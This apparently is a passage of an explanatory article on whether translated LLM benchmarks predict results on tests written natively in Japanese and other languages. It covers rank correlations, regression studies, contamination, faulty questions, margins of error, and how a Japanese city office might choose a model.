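Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard 4* is even broader. Its total score includes programming, the use of software tools, bias and truthfulness as well as general knowledge and translation. That may suit a company choosing a coding assistant, but a model could score high overall despite weak knowledge of Japan. Both Nejumi and Swallow publish separate results, and since May 2026 visitors to the Swallow leaderboard have been able to sort the models by any column, including JamC-QA.

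## When a translated test predicts results on a native one

For many languages and subjects nobody has written a native test, so a translated score has to serve as a substitute. Proxy validity is how far scores on a translated benchmark can stand in for scores on a native one. Researchers can measure it by giving the same models both tests, and the results can answer three separate questions:

1. Do models get the same score on both tests?
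2. Do both tests put the models in the same order?
3. Does the translated score help to predict the native one for someone who already knows roughly how strong each model is?

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose five models take a translated test and a native one.

| Model | Parameters | Translated test | Native test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 90 | 68 |
| B | 70 billion | 85 | 72 |
| C | 30 billion | 78 | 60 |
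| D | 8 billion | 64 | 51 |
| E | 1 billion | 50 | 40 |

Every model scores between 10 and 22 points lower on the native test, but the order hardly changes. A rank correlation expresses this as a number. Kendall's version, written *τ*, takes the models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs, and the tests agree about nine of them, disagreeing only about A and B. *τ* is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

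(9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For *n* models, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The two measures can give different values for the same rankings, so a Kendall figure from one study can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

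You could predict most of the native ranking from the models' parameter counts alone, so a correlation of 0.8 doesn't show that the translated test adds much. Parameter counts don't distinguish model A from model B, and the translated test ranks those two in the wrong order.

A translated test can predict how models rank on a native one without predicting their scores in a particular language. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions when scores were averaged over languages. For eight of their 11 models, the two averages differed by less than a point. In individual languages, however, Llama 3.1 405B's scores on the two sets differed by up to 13 points in one direction and 17 in the other.

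For each model, they also ranked the languages by how well it did in them. The correlation between the rankings from local and translated questions was between 0.45 and 0.88, depending on the model. A developer who used translated questions to decide which language needed more work could therefore choose the wrong one. Replacing human translations with Google Translate's lowered every model's average by 0.4 to 5.8 points, but the two rankings of models still had a correlation of 0.97.

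### Seven comparisons in Nordic and Baltic languages

*Gold vs. Translation* addresses the last two of the three questions. The researchers tested 29 open models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, on MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, about 2,800 in each language. They also gave the models seven native tests.

| Native test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | *τ* with translated MMLU | Top five in common | Top three in common |
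|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET: Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE: Lithuanian exams | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz: Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest: citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE: Estonian exams | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
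| SwedishFacts: people and events in Sweden | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a *τ* of 0.89 means that the two tests rank roughly 22 of those pairs in opposite orders, and a *τ* of 0.51 means that they do so for roughly 100. The *τ* for SwedishFacts is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74.

Skolprov, which has the highest correlation, is a Swedish test that contains little about Sweden. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 125 are on mathematics and physics. MMLU covers much of the same material.

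The wide range of sizes also makes high correlations easier to get. The 29 models fall into four groups: seven with 70 billion parameters or more, eight with 15 to 32 billion, seven with 7 to 9 billion, and seven with less than 2 billion. Only 91 of the 406 pairs of models are within a group. If two tests always ranked models in a larger group above those in a smaller one, but agreed only by chance within each group, their *τ* would average 315/406, or 0.78, though neither could help anyone choose between two models of similar size. Most of the correlations in the table are only a little higher than that. The correlation for SwedishFacts is too low to be explained by models of similar size changing places, because reversing all 91 of those pairs would still leave *τ* at 0.55.

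The top of the ranking matters most to someone choosing a model. On Skolprov, Exam-ET and the Lithuanian exams, the five best models were the same as on translated MMLU. But in five of the seven comparisons, only one model was among the top three on both tests. These five included Skolprov and the Lithuanian exams, where one was the smallest overlap possible because the top five were the same. The leading models may differ too little for either test to rank them reliably.

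### What the translated score adds

Strong models tend to do well on any test, so a high rank correlation may show only that both tests separate strong models from weak ones. To find out whether translated MMLU adds any information beyond that, the researchers fitted two regressions for each native test. A regression finds the weighted sum of known quantities that best predicts another quantity.

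The first regression predicts a model's native score from its size (the logarithm of its parameter count) and its score on Belebele, the reading test, in the same language. The second also uses the model's translated MMLU score. If the second predicts much better, the translated score adds information beyond size and reading ability.

If two models have the same size and the same Swedish Belebele score, but one scores ten points higher on translated MMLU, the second regression predicts that that model will score 10.6 points higher on Skolprov (interval 8.0 to 11.9). On SwedishFacts, the predicted difference is only 1.4 points, and the interval (−1.0 to 3.3) includes zero.

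The next table shows how much of the variation between models each regression explains. Size and Belebele leave some of that variation unexplained, and the remainder column shows the share of this unexplained part that translated MMLU explains.

| Native test | Explained by size and Belebele | Added by translated MMLU | Share of the remainder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 12.8% | 89% | Robust |
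| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 89.0% | 7.6% | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93.4% | 4.1% | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 95.4% | 2.4% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 81.8% | 5.9% | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.1% | 0.9% | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 3.5% | 5% | Null |

The amount that translated MMLU adds can mislead by itself. It adds more for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET, but model size and Belebele had already explained most of the variation in Exam-ET scores. With 29 models, a column of random numbers would explain about 4% of the remaining variation on average (1/26), so the 5% for SwedishFacts is close to what chance would give.

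The labels in the last column depend on three checks. The improvement has to be statistically significant. The weight on translated MMLU has to stay clearly above zero when the researchers redraw the set of models at random, with repeats, 5,000 times. The result also has to hold when any one of the 17 model families, such as Llama, is left out. Four comparisons passed all three checks and are labelled robust. The Danish result lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without Qwen, so both are labelled marginal. Results labelled null failed the first check and had an interval that included zero.

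Size is a crude measure of a model's strength. BLOOMZ 560M, from 2022, and Qwen3 0.6B, from 2025, are almost equally large, but the newer model benefited from three more years of research. Translated MMLU might improve the predictions only by showing which models are better trained, and the English original could do that just as well. The researchers therefore added each model's English MMLU score to both regressions. The translated score still significantly improved the predictions for six of the seven native tests, including the two marginal ones. This is good evidence that a translated score can be useful even when an English one is available, although the two scores are so closely related that a regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

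### Why SwedishFacts is hard to interpret

The null result may arise because MMLU contains nothing about Swedish people and events, but the test format may also contribute. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests in which models write their own answers, while MMLU, Belebele and the other native tests are multiple choice. A model may be good at eliminating wrong options but bad at recalling a name without help, or it may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring software rejects. Either would weaken the link with translated MMLU, even if the questions had nothing to do with Sweden.

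Size and Belebele also predict SwedishFacts badly, explaining 35% of the variation compared with at least 82% for every other test. This fits both explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate them. They suggest adding open-ended tests with little local content or multiple-choice tests about Sweden.

The two scores may still be related despite the null label. When the researchers included English MMLU, the interval for the weight on the translated score was entirely above zero (0.06 to 0.48), though the improvement in prediction was still not significant.

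The Danish citizenship exams are the closest thing to a control. They are multiple choice, and GPT-5.2 labelled 95% of their questions culturally sensitive. Its labels matched the majority view of three native speakers on 90.6% of a 500-question sample from all the native tests. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.82, but the translated score added little. Local content may therefore weaken a translated test as a predictor without making it useless.

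However, the share of culturally sensitive questions doesn't predict failure by itself. In NRK-Quiz 86% of the questions are culturally sensitive, and in the Lithuanian exams 69% are, yet both results were robust. Only 17% of the Estonian INCLUDE questions are, but their result was marginal. That test has 224 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 on NRK-Quiz, and chance affects the ranking more.

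*Gold vs. Translation* attributes the overall pattern to how much the content of the translated test overlaps with that of the native one. That fits Skolprov and Exam-ET well. NRK-Quiz is harder to explain this way, because it covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs. Perhaps models that retain more of their training data do better on both MMLU and Norwegian trivia. If so, the translated score would predict NRK-Quiz results only if the models were trained on similar amounts of text about Norway.

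### Agreement with human preferences

A native exam isn't the only standard for judging a translated test. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with the preferences of people using Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. The site turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, it should win a share of votes equal to

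1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

At the end of 2024, the 30 models' ratings in Chinese ranged from 1,018 to 1,279. The highest-rated model should win about 82% of its contests with the lowest-rated one.

The table shows Spearman correlations between benchmark scores and these ratings.

| Test | Origin | Chinese | French, German, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translated | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
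| ARC (science) | Translated by Google | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| CMMLU (exams) | Written in Chinese | 0.68 | – |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Translated by Google | 0.55 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| Global MMLU | Translated by people | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| MMLU | Translated by Google | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| XNLI (sentence pairs) | Translated by people | 0.23 | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Translated by people | 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.30 (no French result) |

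Wu and colleagues conclude from the figures for CMMLU and the two versions of MMLU that native tests match local users' judgments better than translated ones. Other papers, such as *Gold vs. Translation*, repeat this as a finding about localised benchmarks in general, but the comparison involves only one native test in one language.

The rest of the table further weakens the conclusion. Two translated tests, ARC and MGSM, matched Chinese users' preferences better than CMMLU did. The translated tests range from 0.11 to 0.86 in Chinese, while CMMLU and translated MMLU differ by only about 0.2. A test's subject seems to matter more here than its original language.

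Replacing Google's translation of MMLU with a human one raised the Chinese correlation by only 0.014, so better translation does not explain CMMLU's advantage over MMLU. CMMLU's questions are a more likely reason, but they differ from MMLU's in subject and difficulty as well as in being Chinese.

Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. For 30 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.43 to 0.84, and for 0.47 from about 0.14 to 0.71. The intervals overlap, but because the same models took both tests, the difference between the correlations may be more certain than the overlap suggests.

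The team also did not control for the models' general strength. In the six languages where the team examined user requests, 30% to 45% of requests were about writing and only 3% to 7% were about mathematics, so MGSM probably predicts preferences well because mathematics separated strong models from weak ones in 2024. All 30 models were open and had 32 billion parameters or fewer, some as few as one billion, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

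### Evidence from Korean and Japanese

*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) compares models' scores on Korean professional exams with their scores on matching subjects in OpenAI's Korean translation of MMLU. The gap was fairly small in medicine and much larger in law, where the translated questions are about American rules. Harder Korean exams could also produce a gap, but if that were the whole explanation, the gap in medicine would probably be similar. The result fits the high correlation for Skolprov, which has many medical questions. However, it concerns the size of scores, and models could rank the same on both tests despite a large gap.

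For Japanese, the results in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* allow an estimate. JMMLU consists mostly of translated MMLU questions, and the same models also took several tests written in Japanese. The study's principal component analysis of the 20 models trained from scratch makes it possible to work out roughly how JMMLU correlates with each of the others. For each component, multiply the share of variation it explains by the two tests' loadings, add up the results, and multiply by 19, the number of tests. For JMMLU and NIILC, the questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, the first two components give

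19 × (0.656 × 0.26 × (−0.05) + 0.170 × 0.14 × 0.54) = 0.08

Adding the third and fourth components changes this to 0.09. The table shows the results for several tests, using all four.

| Test | How models answer | Correlation with JMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, in English | Choose an option | 0.9 |
| JSQuAD: questions on Japanese passages | Write | 0.9 |
| JCommonsenseQA: everyday common sense | Choose an option | 0.8 |
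| TriviaQA: general trivia, in English | Write | 0.7 |
| JEMHopQA: facts from Japanese Wikipedia | Write | 0.4 |
| NIILC: facts from Japanese Wikipedia | Write | 0.1 |

JMMLU scores therefore predicted results on tests of Japanese reading and common sense well, but hardly predicted results on NIILC. These correlations are between scores, not ranks, so they aren't directly comparable with the values of *τ* from the Nordic and Baltic study.

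The table is also relevant to the SwedishFacts puzzle. Models write their answers in JSQuAD and TriviaQA too, and both correlate well with JMMLU. Written answers alone therefore don't prevent a strong correlation, which makes local knowledge the likelier cause of a weak one in Japanese and perhaps in Swedish. The evidence is indirect, because JSQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer and TriviaQA is in English.

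The choice of models contributes a lot to the low figure for NIILC. Five of the 20 were Japanese models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, which did well on questions about Japan for their size. Most of the others, including the largest, were trained mainly on English. The correlation would probably have been higher among models with similar training data.

Newer scores support that explanation. Yano and Sasano's results for nine models on the Japanese MMLU-ProX, which is translated, and JamC-QA, which is native, give a *τ* of 0.67. The two tests rank six of the 36 pairs of models in opposite orders, and each of those pairs includes at least one of the three models with special training in Japanese (two Qwen3 Swallow models and LLM-jp 4). The six general models, from GPT-5 down to Qwen3 8B, come in the same order on both tests. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' Chinese comparison, the two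 models that scored significantly higher on native exams were ones their developers had optimised for Chinese.

General models can also change places with each other, as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on JMMMU, the Japanese test with images, and nine models are too few for a reliable rule. But if two models change places between a translated test and a native one, one may well be a general model and the other a Japanese one.

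### Uses that the results support

A translated exam is a reasonable way to narrow a long list of general models to about five, particularly for work in medicine, science or mathematics. The top five models were the same on both tests in three of the seven Nordic and Baltic comparisons, and at least four of the five were the same in the comparison with NRK-Quiz. The top three rarely matched, so choosing the best of those five requires a different test.

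The results don't support treating a translated score as the percentage a model would get on native questions, or using it to decide which language a model handles worst. They also give little reason to trust it to predict how well a model answers factual questions about one country, or whether a Japanese model would serve users in Japan better than a general one.

Even the supported use is less certain in Japanese. *Gold vs. Translation* covers five European languages that use the Latin alphabet, and its translations all come from DeepL. Estonian is unrelated to English, and its school exams still gave a robust result, so belonging to another language family doesn't by itself make a translated test fail. But Japanese also differs from English in word order and script, and the researchers call typologically distant languages an open question. The tests needed for a Japanese version of their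 regression already exist: MMLU-ProX as the translated exam, Belebele as the measure of reading, and JamC-QA and the bar exam questions as native targets. Because JamC-QA is multiple choice, it could also show whether a translated exam fails to predict local knowledge when both tests use that format.

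## The argument for native tests and the objections to it

Some researchers think developers should test how well models work in Japanese with questions originally written in Japanese. *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (2023) made an early version of this argument. It used exam papers from the health ministry's website because their content matches how people in Japan would use a model and their wording has no traces of translation.

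The general argument has four premises:

1. A test should sample what its users need.
2. Translated tests leave part of that out.
3. Scores on translated tests do not reliably predict how a model does on the missing part.
4. Native tests measure the missing part accurately.

Therefore, developers should judge ability in Japanese with native tests.

Premise 2 has the best support, since MMLU has almost nothing on Japanese culture. Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help much in choosing a test until someone specifies who the users are. Testing a model for students who want help with algebra requires different questions from testing one for residents who ask about pensions.

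The evidence for Premise 3 is mixed. *Gold vs. Translation* found that translated MMLU predicted results on Swedish licensing exams well but added almost nothing to predictions of performance on questions about Swedish facts. Nobody has repeated the analysis in Japanese. Premise 4 is the weakest, because native tests can be small, faulty or already in the models' training data.

The conclusion is also too strong, because the premises support using native tests for whatever translated tests leave out but don't support giving up translated tests. Someone who needs a model for both arithmetic and Japanese tax law has to test both, and a translated test may be good enough for the arithmetic.

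### Comparing Japanese with other languages

As with TyDi QA, scores on native tests in different languages are not comparable. This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to know which language needs more work. It matters much less to someone in Japan who is choosing between models, because all the models answer the same Japanese questions.

Human results can partly replace the missing comparison. In the multiple-choice section of Japan's 2026 bar exam, candidates averaged 118.1 marks out of 175, and the pass mark was 99. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, scored 88 without access to legal texts. A developer could compare the same model with candidates for a Korean exam. The comparison would be rough because candidates and pass marks differ between countries, but it would be more informative than raw percentages alone.

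### What a native test costs

Writing new questions takes a lot of work. For MSQA, Chen and colleagues needed native speakers to write the questions and check them in several rounds.

Building a native test from existing exams takes less work than writing new questions. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) turned six Japanese financial exams into a test of 321 questions on subjects such as accounting, tax and banking. An AI coding agent wrote software to extract the questions from the published files. A native speaker then compared every question with the original page, which took about 12 hours.

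Careful translation isn't cheap either. Huang and colleagues needed three native speakers to edit each item in BenchMAX. Translation saves the most when a developer wants many languages, because a single English test can supply all of them, while native tests need new sources and new questions for each language.

### Published exams and training data

A model may have trained on past exam questions, such as the bar exam questions in JBE-QA. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a web search for questions from two Polish exams held in autumn 2023. Near-exact copies were much more common for the exam that every new doctor takes than for a specialist one. For the specialist exam, none of the top search results contained both a question and its answer. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, though a copy there doesn't prove that a model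 trained on it.

*From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* reports that about 1.9% of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean test collected from exam websites, overlapped with the Korean part of FineWeb2, a collection of training text. A newer test, built from the latest official exam papers for 14 professions, had no overlap. The search covered only this collection and could find only matching strings of words, so it may have missed some copies.

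Models can memorise translated tests too. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for signs of memorising any of nine tests, by rewording each question nine times and measuring whether the models did better on the original wording. For MGSM, the translated arithmetic test, they found signs of memorisation in 45.5% of the combinations of model and language. The figure was 1.7% for Global MMLU, which is also translated, and 1.0% for INCLUDE, which is native. At the threshold they used, chance alone could flag about 5% of combinations, so the last two figures are not evidence of memorisation.

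The age of a test therefore seems to matter more than its origin. But translation adds one risk. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which models that had seen a test in English also scored higher on its translations.

Using new exams is a good defence against models having seen the questions in training. JFinBench uses exam papers from May to August 2026, after the reported end of the training data for all 12 models tested. But even a new exam may contain old questions. The Polish study found that some questions return in the same or similar form from year to year.

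Shin used older Japanese bar exam papers to check whether Qwen3.8 27B had memorised them. If it had, it should have done better on them than on the 2026 paper. Without legal texts, it scored between 69 and 94 on papers from 2019 to 2023, and 88 on the 2026 paper. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the papers differ in difficulty. The pass mark was 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026, so an easy paper in 2026 could hide an advantage on the older ones.

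### The margin of error on small tests

The questions in a test are a sample of those its authors could have asked, so every score has a margin of error. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The table shows the margin for a model with 70% accuracy, if every question counts equally.

| Test | Questions | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
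| JamC-QA | 2,309 | ±1.9 |
| JFinBench | 321 | ±5.0 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian part | 224 | ±6.0 |
| One Japanese bar exam paper | 77 | ±10.2 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

A comparison of two models on the same questions depends only on those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If *b* is the share that only model A gets right, and *c* the share that only model B gets right, the gap between them is *b* − *c*, with a margin of

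1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

Suppose model A alone answers 12% of the questions correctly (*b*) and model B alone answers 7% correctly (*c*). A's five-point lead has a margin of error of ±1.8 points on a test with 2,309 questions and ±5.7 points on one with 224, so only the larger test is enough to show that A is better.

Scores also vary between runs. Shin ran each system four times on one bar exam paper, and a system's highest and lowest results differed by 10 to 16 marks out of 175. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it does not make up for having few questions.

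A translated test with 224 questions would have the same margin of error. But translators can start from about 14,000 MMLU questions, while native tests often have only a few hundred.

The margin also doesn't cover bias in the choice of questions. Oka and colleagues removed the questions from JamC-QA that were easy for weak models. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam test with images, kept questions that several models had missed. According to its paper, these are not a random sample of Korean exam questions.

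### Faulty questions in native tests

Native tests can have faulty questions too. *JAMMEval* (Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) checked seven Japanese tests in which models answer questions about photographs, documents or charts. Some questions had several reasonable answers, some had a wrong answer in the key, and others could be answered without the image.

The team's earlier Japanese paper, also called *JAMMEval* (杉浦, 前田 and colleagues, 2026), gives examples. One question asks what people in Japan call the fish-shaped decorations in a picture. Anyone who knows the word *koinobori* can answer without looking at the picture. Another asks how a parent would typically reply to a child who asks "Is there someone inside?" The answer key gives "Hmm, I wonder", but a parent could reasonably say something else.

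The researchers corrected the questions themselves, and outside annotators then reviewed them again. They rewrote faulty questions where they could, because some of the tests had fewer than 100 questions, and ended up with 1,592 of the original 1,925. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models before and after the changes, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

| Test | Before | After | Rank correlation |
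|---|---|---|---|
| JGraphQA: charts and tables | 82.5 | 85.7 | 1.00 |
| JA-Multi-Image-VQA: several images at once | 66.5 | 71.1 | 0.99 |
| CVQA-JA: Japanese culture | 62.6 | 65.3 | 0.96 |
| Heron-Bench: Japanese culture | 46.9 | 62.2 | 0.95 |
| JA-VLM-Bench: Japanese culture | 64.1 | 64.9 | 0.88 |
| CC-OCR-JA: text in photographs | 22.4 | 65.8 | 0.78 |
| JDocQA: documents from public institutions | 42.5 | 68.8 | 0.77 |

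The higher scores don't measure the effect of the faults alone, because annotators also replaced some questions with new ones. In CC-OCR-JA they changed the task from copying all the text in a photograph to answering a short question about it.

Sugiura and colleagues conclude that the rankings stayed largely the same. That is true of most of the tests but less true of JDocQA. With ten models, a correlation of 0.77 means that a model typically moved about two places, which could change which model someone chooses.

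More than half of the questions in JGraphQA and CVQA-JA needed no changes, and both tests had been checked before publication. Even checked questions can be too easy to guess. In the earlier paper, GPT-4o correctly answered about 45% of the revised multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Native tests in other languages have similar faults. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* used GPT-4o to check KMMLU and found faults in 7.66% of its questions, including some that gave away the answer. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes a check of MILU, a set of questions from Indian exams. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat removed more than 3,500 questions, many of them incomplete or missing the chart they referred to, and repaired about 750 others. Three models then scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher.

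Scoring software can misgrade answers even when the questions are sound. *JMMMU-Pro* reports that the original software for JMMMU, the Japanese test with images, often failed to parse the longer replies of recent reasoning models.

These faults weaken Premise 4, but they are no reason to prefer translated tests. A translated test can inherit the same kinds of faults from its English source and add translation errors.

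### Trivia, reasoning and writing

A high score on JamC-QA is weak evidence that a model reasons or writes well in Japanese. A model may know the word for putting away New Year decorations and still write a poor letter. Yano and Sasano describe JamC-QA as a test of niche knowledge, and they measure language understanding with a separate test.

This is a good objection to relying on quizzes, but native tests can take other forms. Shiotani and colleagues test replies in conversations, and J-ClinicalBench includes clinical writing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* describes a test in which experts write questions on subjects such as law, food and literature, with an ideal answer and grading criteria for each. OpenAI used its own strongest models to filter the draft questions, which may make the test harder for those models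 than for others.

Shin's results show that an exam may reveal little about professional work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 bar exam, but in a review of Japanese contracts it covered 47.5% of the points on a checklist. Nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, though it is not necessarily poor, since a good lawyer might also leave out some of those points.

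Two native tests of the same subject can rank models differently. Of the four open models that Shin compared, Qwen3 Swallow 32B did best on single true-or-false statements about law but worst on the 2026 bar exam, with 82 marks. Exam questions often combine several statements, and the model gave no readable answer to 12% of the questions. Shin attributes this to long reasoning that used up the output limit.

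### When to use each kind of test

In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat argued that translated, localised and native tests complement one another. They distinguished the aim of comparing languages from that of reflecting the lives of the people who speak them.

A translated test is suitable for checking whether a model can do the same task in two languages. A localised test shows whether it can still do the task in a local setting. One study, cited by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, adapted school arithmetic problems to different regions without changing the mathematics and found consistent differences in scores. A native test is necessary when the ability being tested depends on local knowledge or conventions.

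This position is more convincing than the original conclusion because it accounts for what translated tests leave out but doesn't require native tests to measure everything. Onohara and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of test in JMMMU, which has separate scores for translated questions and questions written for Japan.

The argument for native tests doesn't settle which model to choose when the tests disagree. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, but it scored 83.4% on JFinBench to Astra's 93.6%. A software company and an accountant could reasonably choose different models.

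### How a Japanese city office could choose a model

Suppose a city office in Japan wants a model to answer residents' questions about taxes, pensions and moving house. Staff would also use it to read official documents and draft letters. Most residents write in Japanese, but some write in English.

| What the office wants to know | Suitable test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are worth a closer look? | MMLU-ProX in Japanese | Translated |
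| Which ones know Japanese law and administration? | The law and government questions in JamC-QA | Native |
| Which ones can read official documents? | The corrected version of JDocQA | Native |
| Can they apply this city's fees and deadlines? | Another city's questions, with the local details changed | Localised |
| Do they answer as well in English? | The office's own questions, translated into English | Translated |
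| Which one answers this city's residents best? | Past enquiries, with answers checked by staff | Native |
| Which one writes the best letters? | Letters to residents, graded by staff | Native |

The office may not be allowed to send residents' documents to an outside company. It would then need an open model that runs on computers it controls, which could limit its choice considerably. On JFinBench, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 points lower than Claude Fable 5. On the tax accountant exam alone, the gap was 31 points (48.1% against 79.4%).

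The office should test each model with the documents it would have when in use. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models tested on JFinBench web access and a terminal for calculations, the gap between the best open model and the best closed one shrank to about four points. The ranking changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. On 140 questions about Japanese statutes, Shin found that Qwen3.8 27B's score rose from 58.0% to 93.6% when it was given the relevant article. A general model is unlikely to know one city's rules, so finding and using the right document may matter more than what the model learned in training.

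For the final choice, staff could take 300 past enquiries, remove personal details and write correct answers. Suppose model A answers 264 correctly (88%) and model B answers 252 (84%), with 30 that only A gets right and 18 that only B does. The four-point gap has a margin of error of ±4.5 points, so the office can't yet tell which model is more accurate. It could test more enquiries or look at how serious the mistakes are.

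The office should report results separately for each kind of work, with the number of questions, the margin of error and the share of replies that the scoring software couldn't read. It should also state whether each test is translated, localised or native, and which documents the models could use. The date also matters, because tax and pension rules change. JFinBench's instructions specify which date's laws apply, for example those in force on 1 April 2026.

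Readers also need to know whether a test was public before the model's training ended. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 87% of the 23 model releases they examined included no analysis of whether test questions had been in the training data. The office's own enquiries are less likely to have been in that data, provided the office has never published them.
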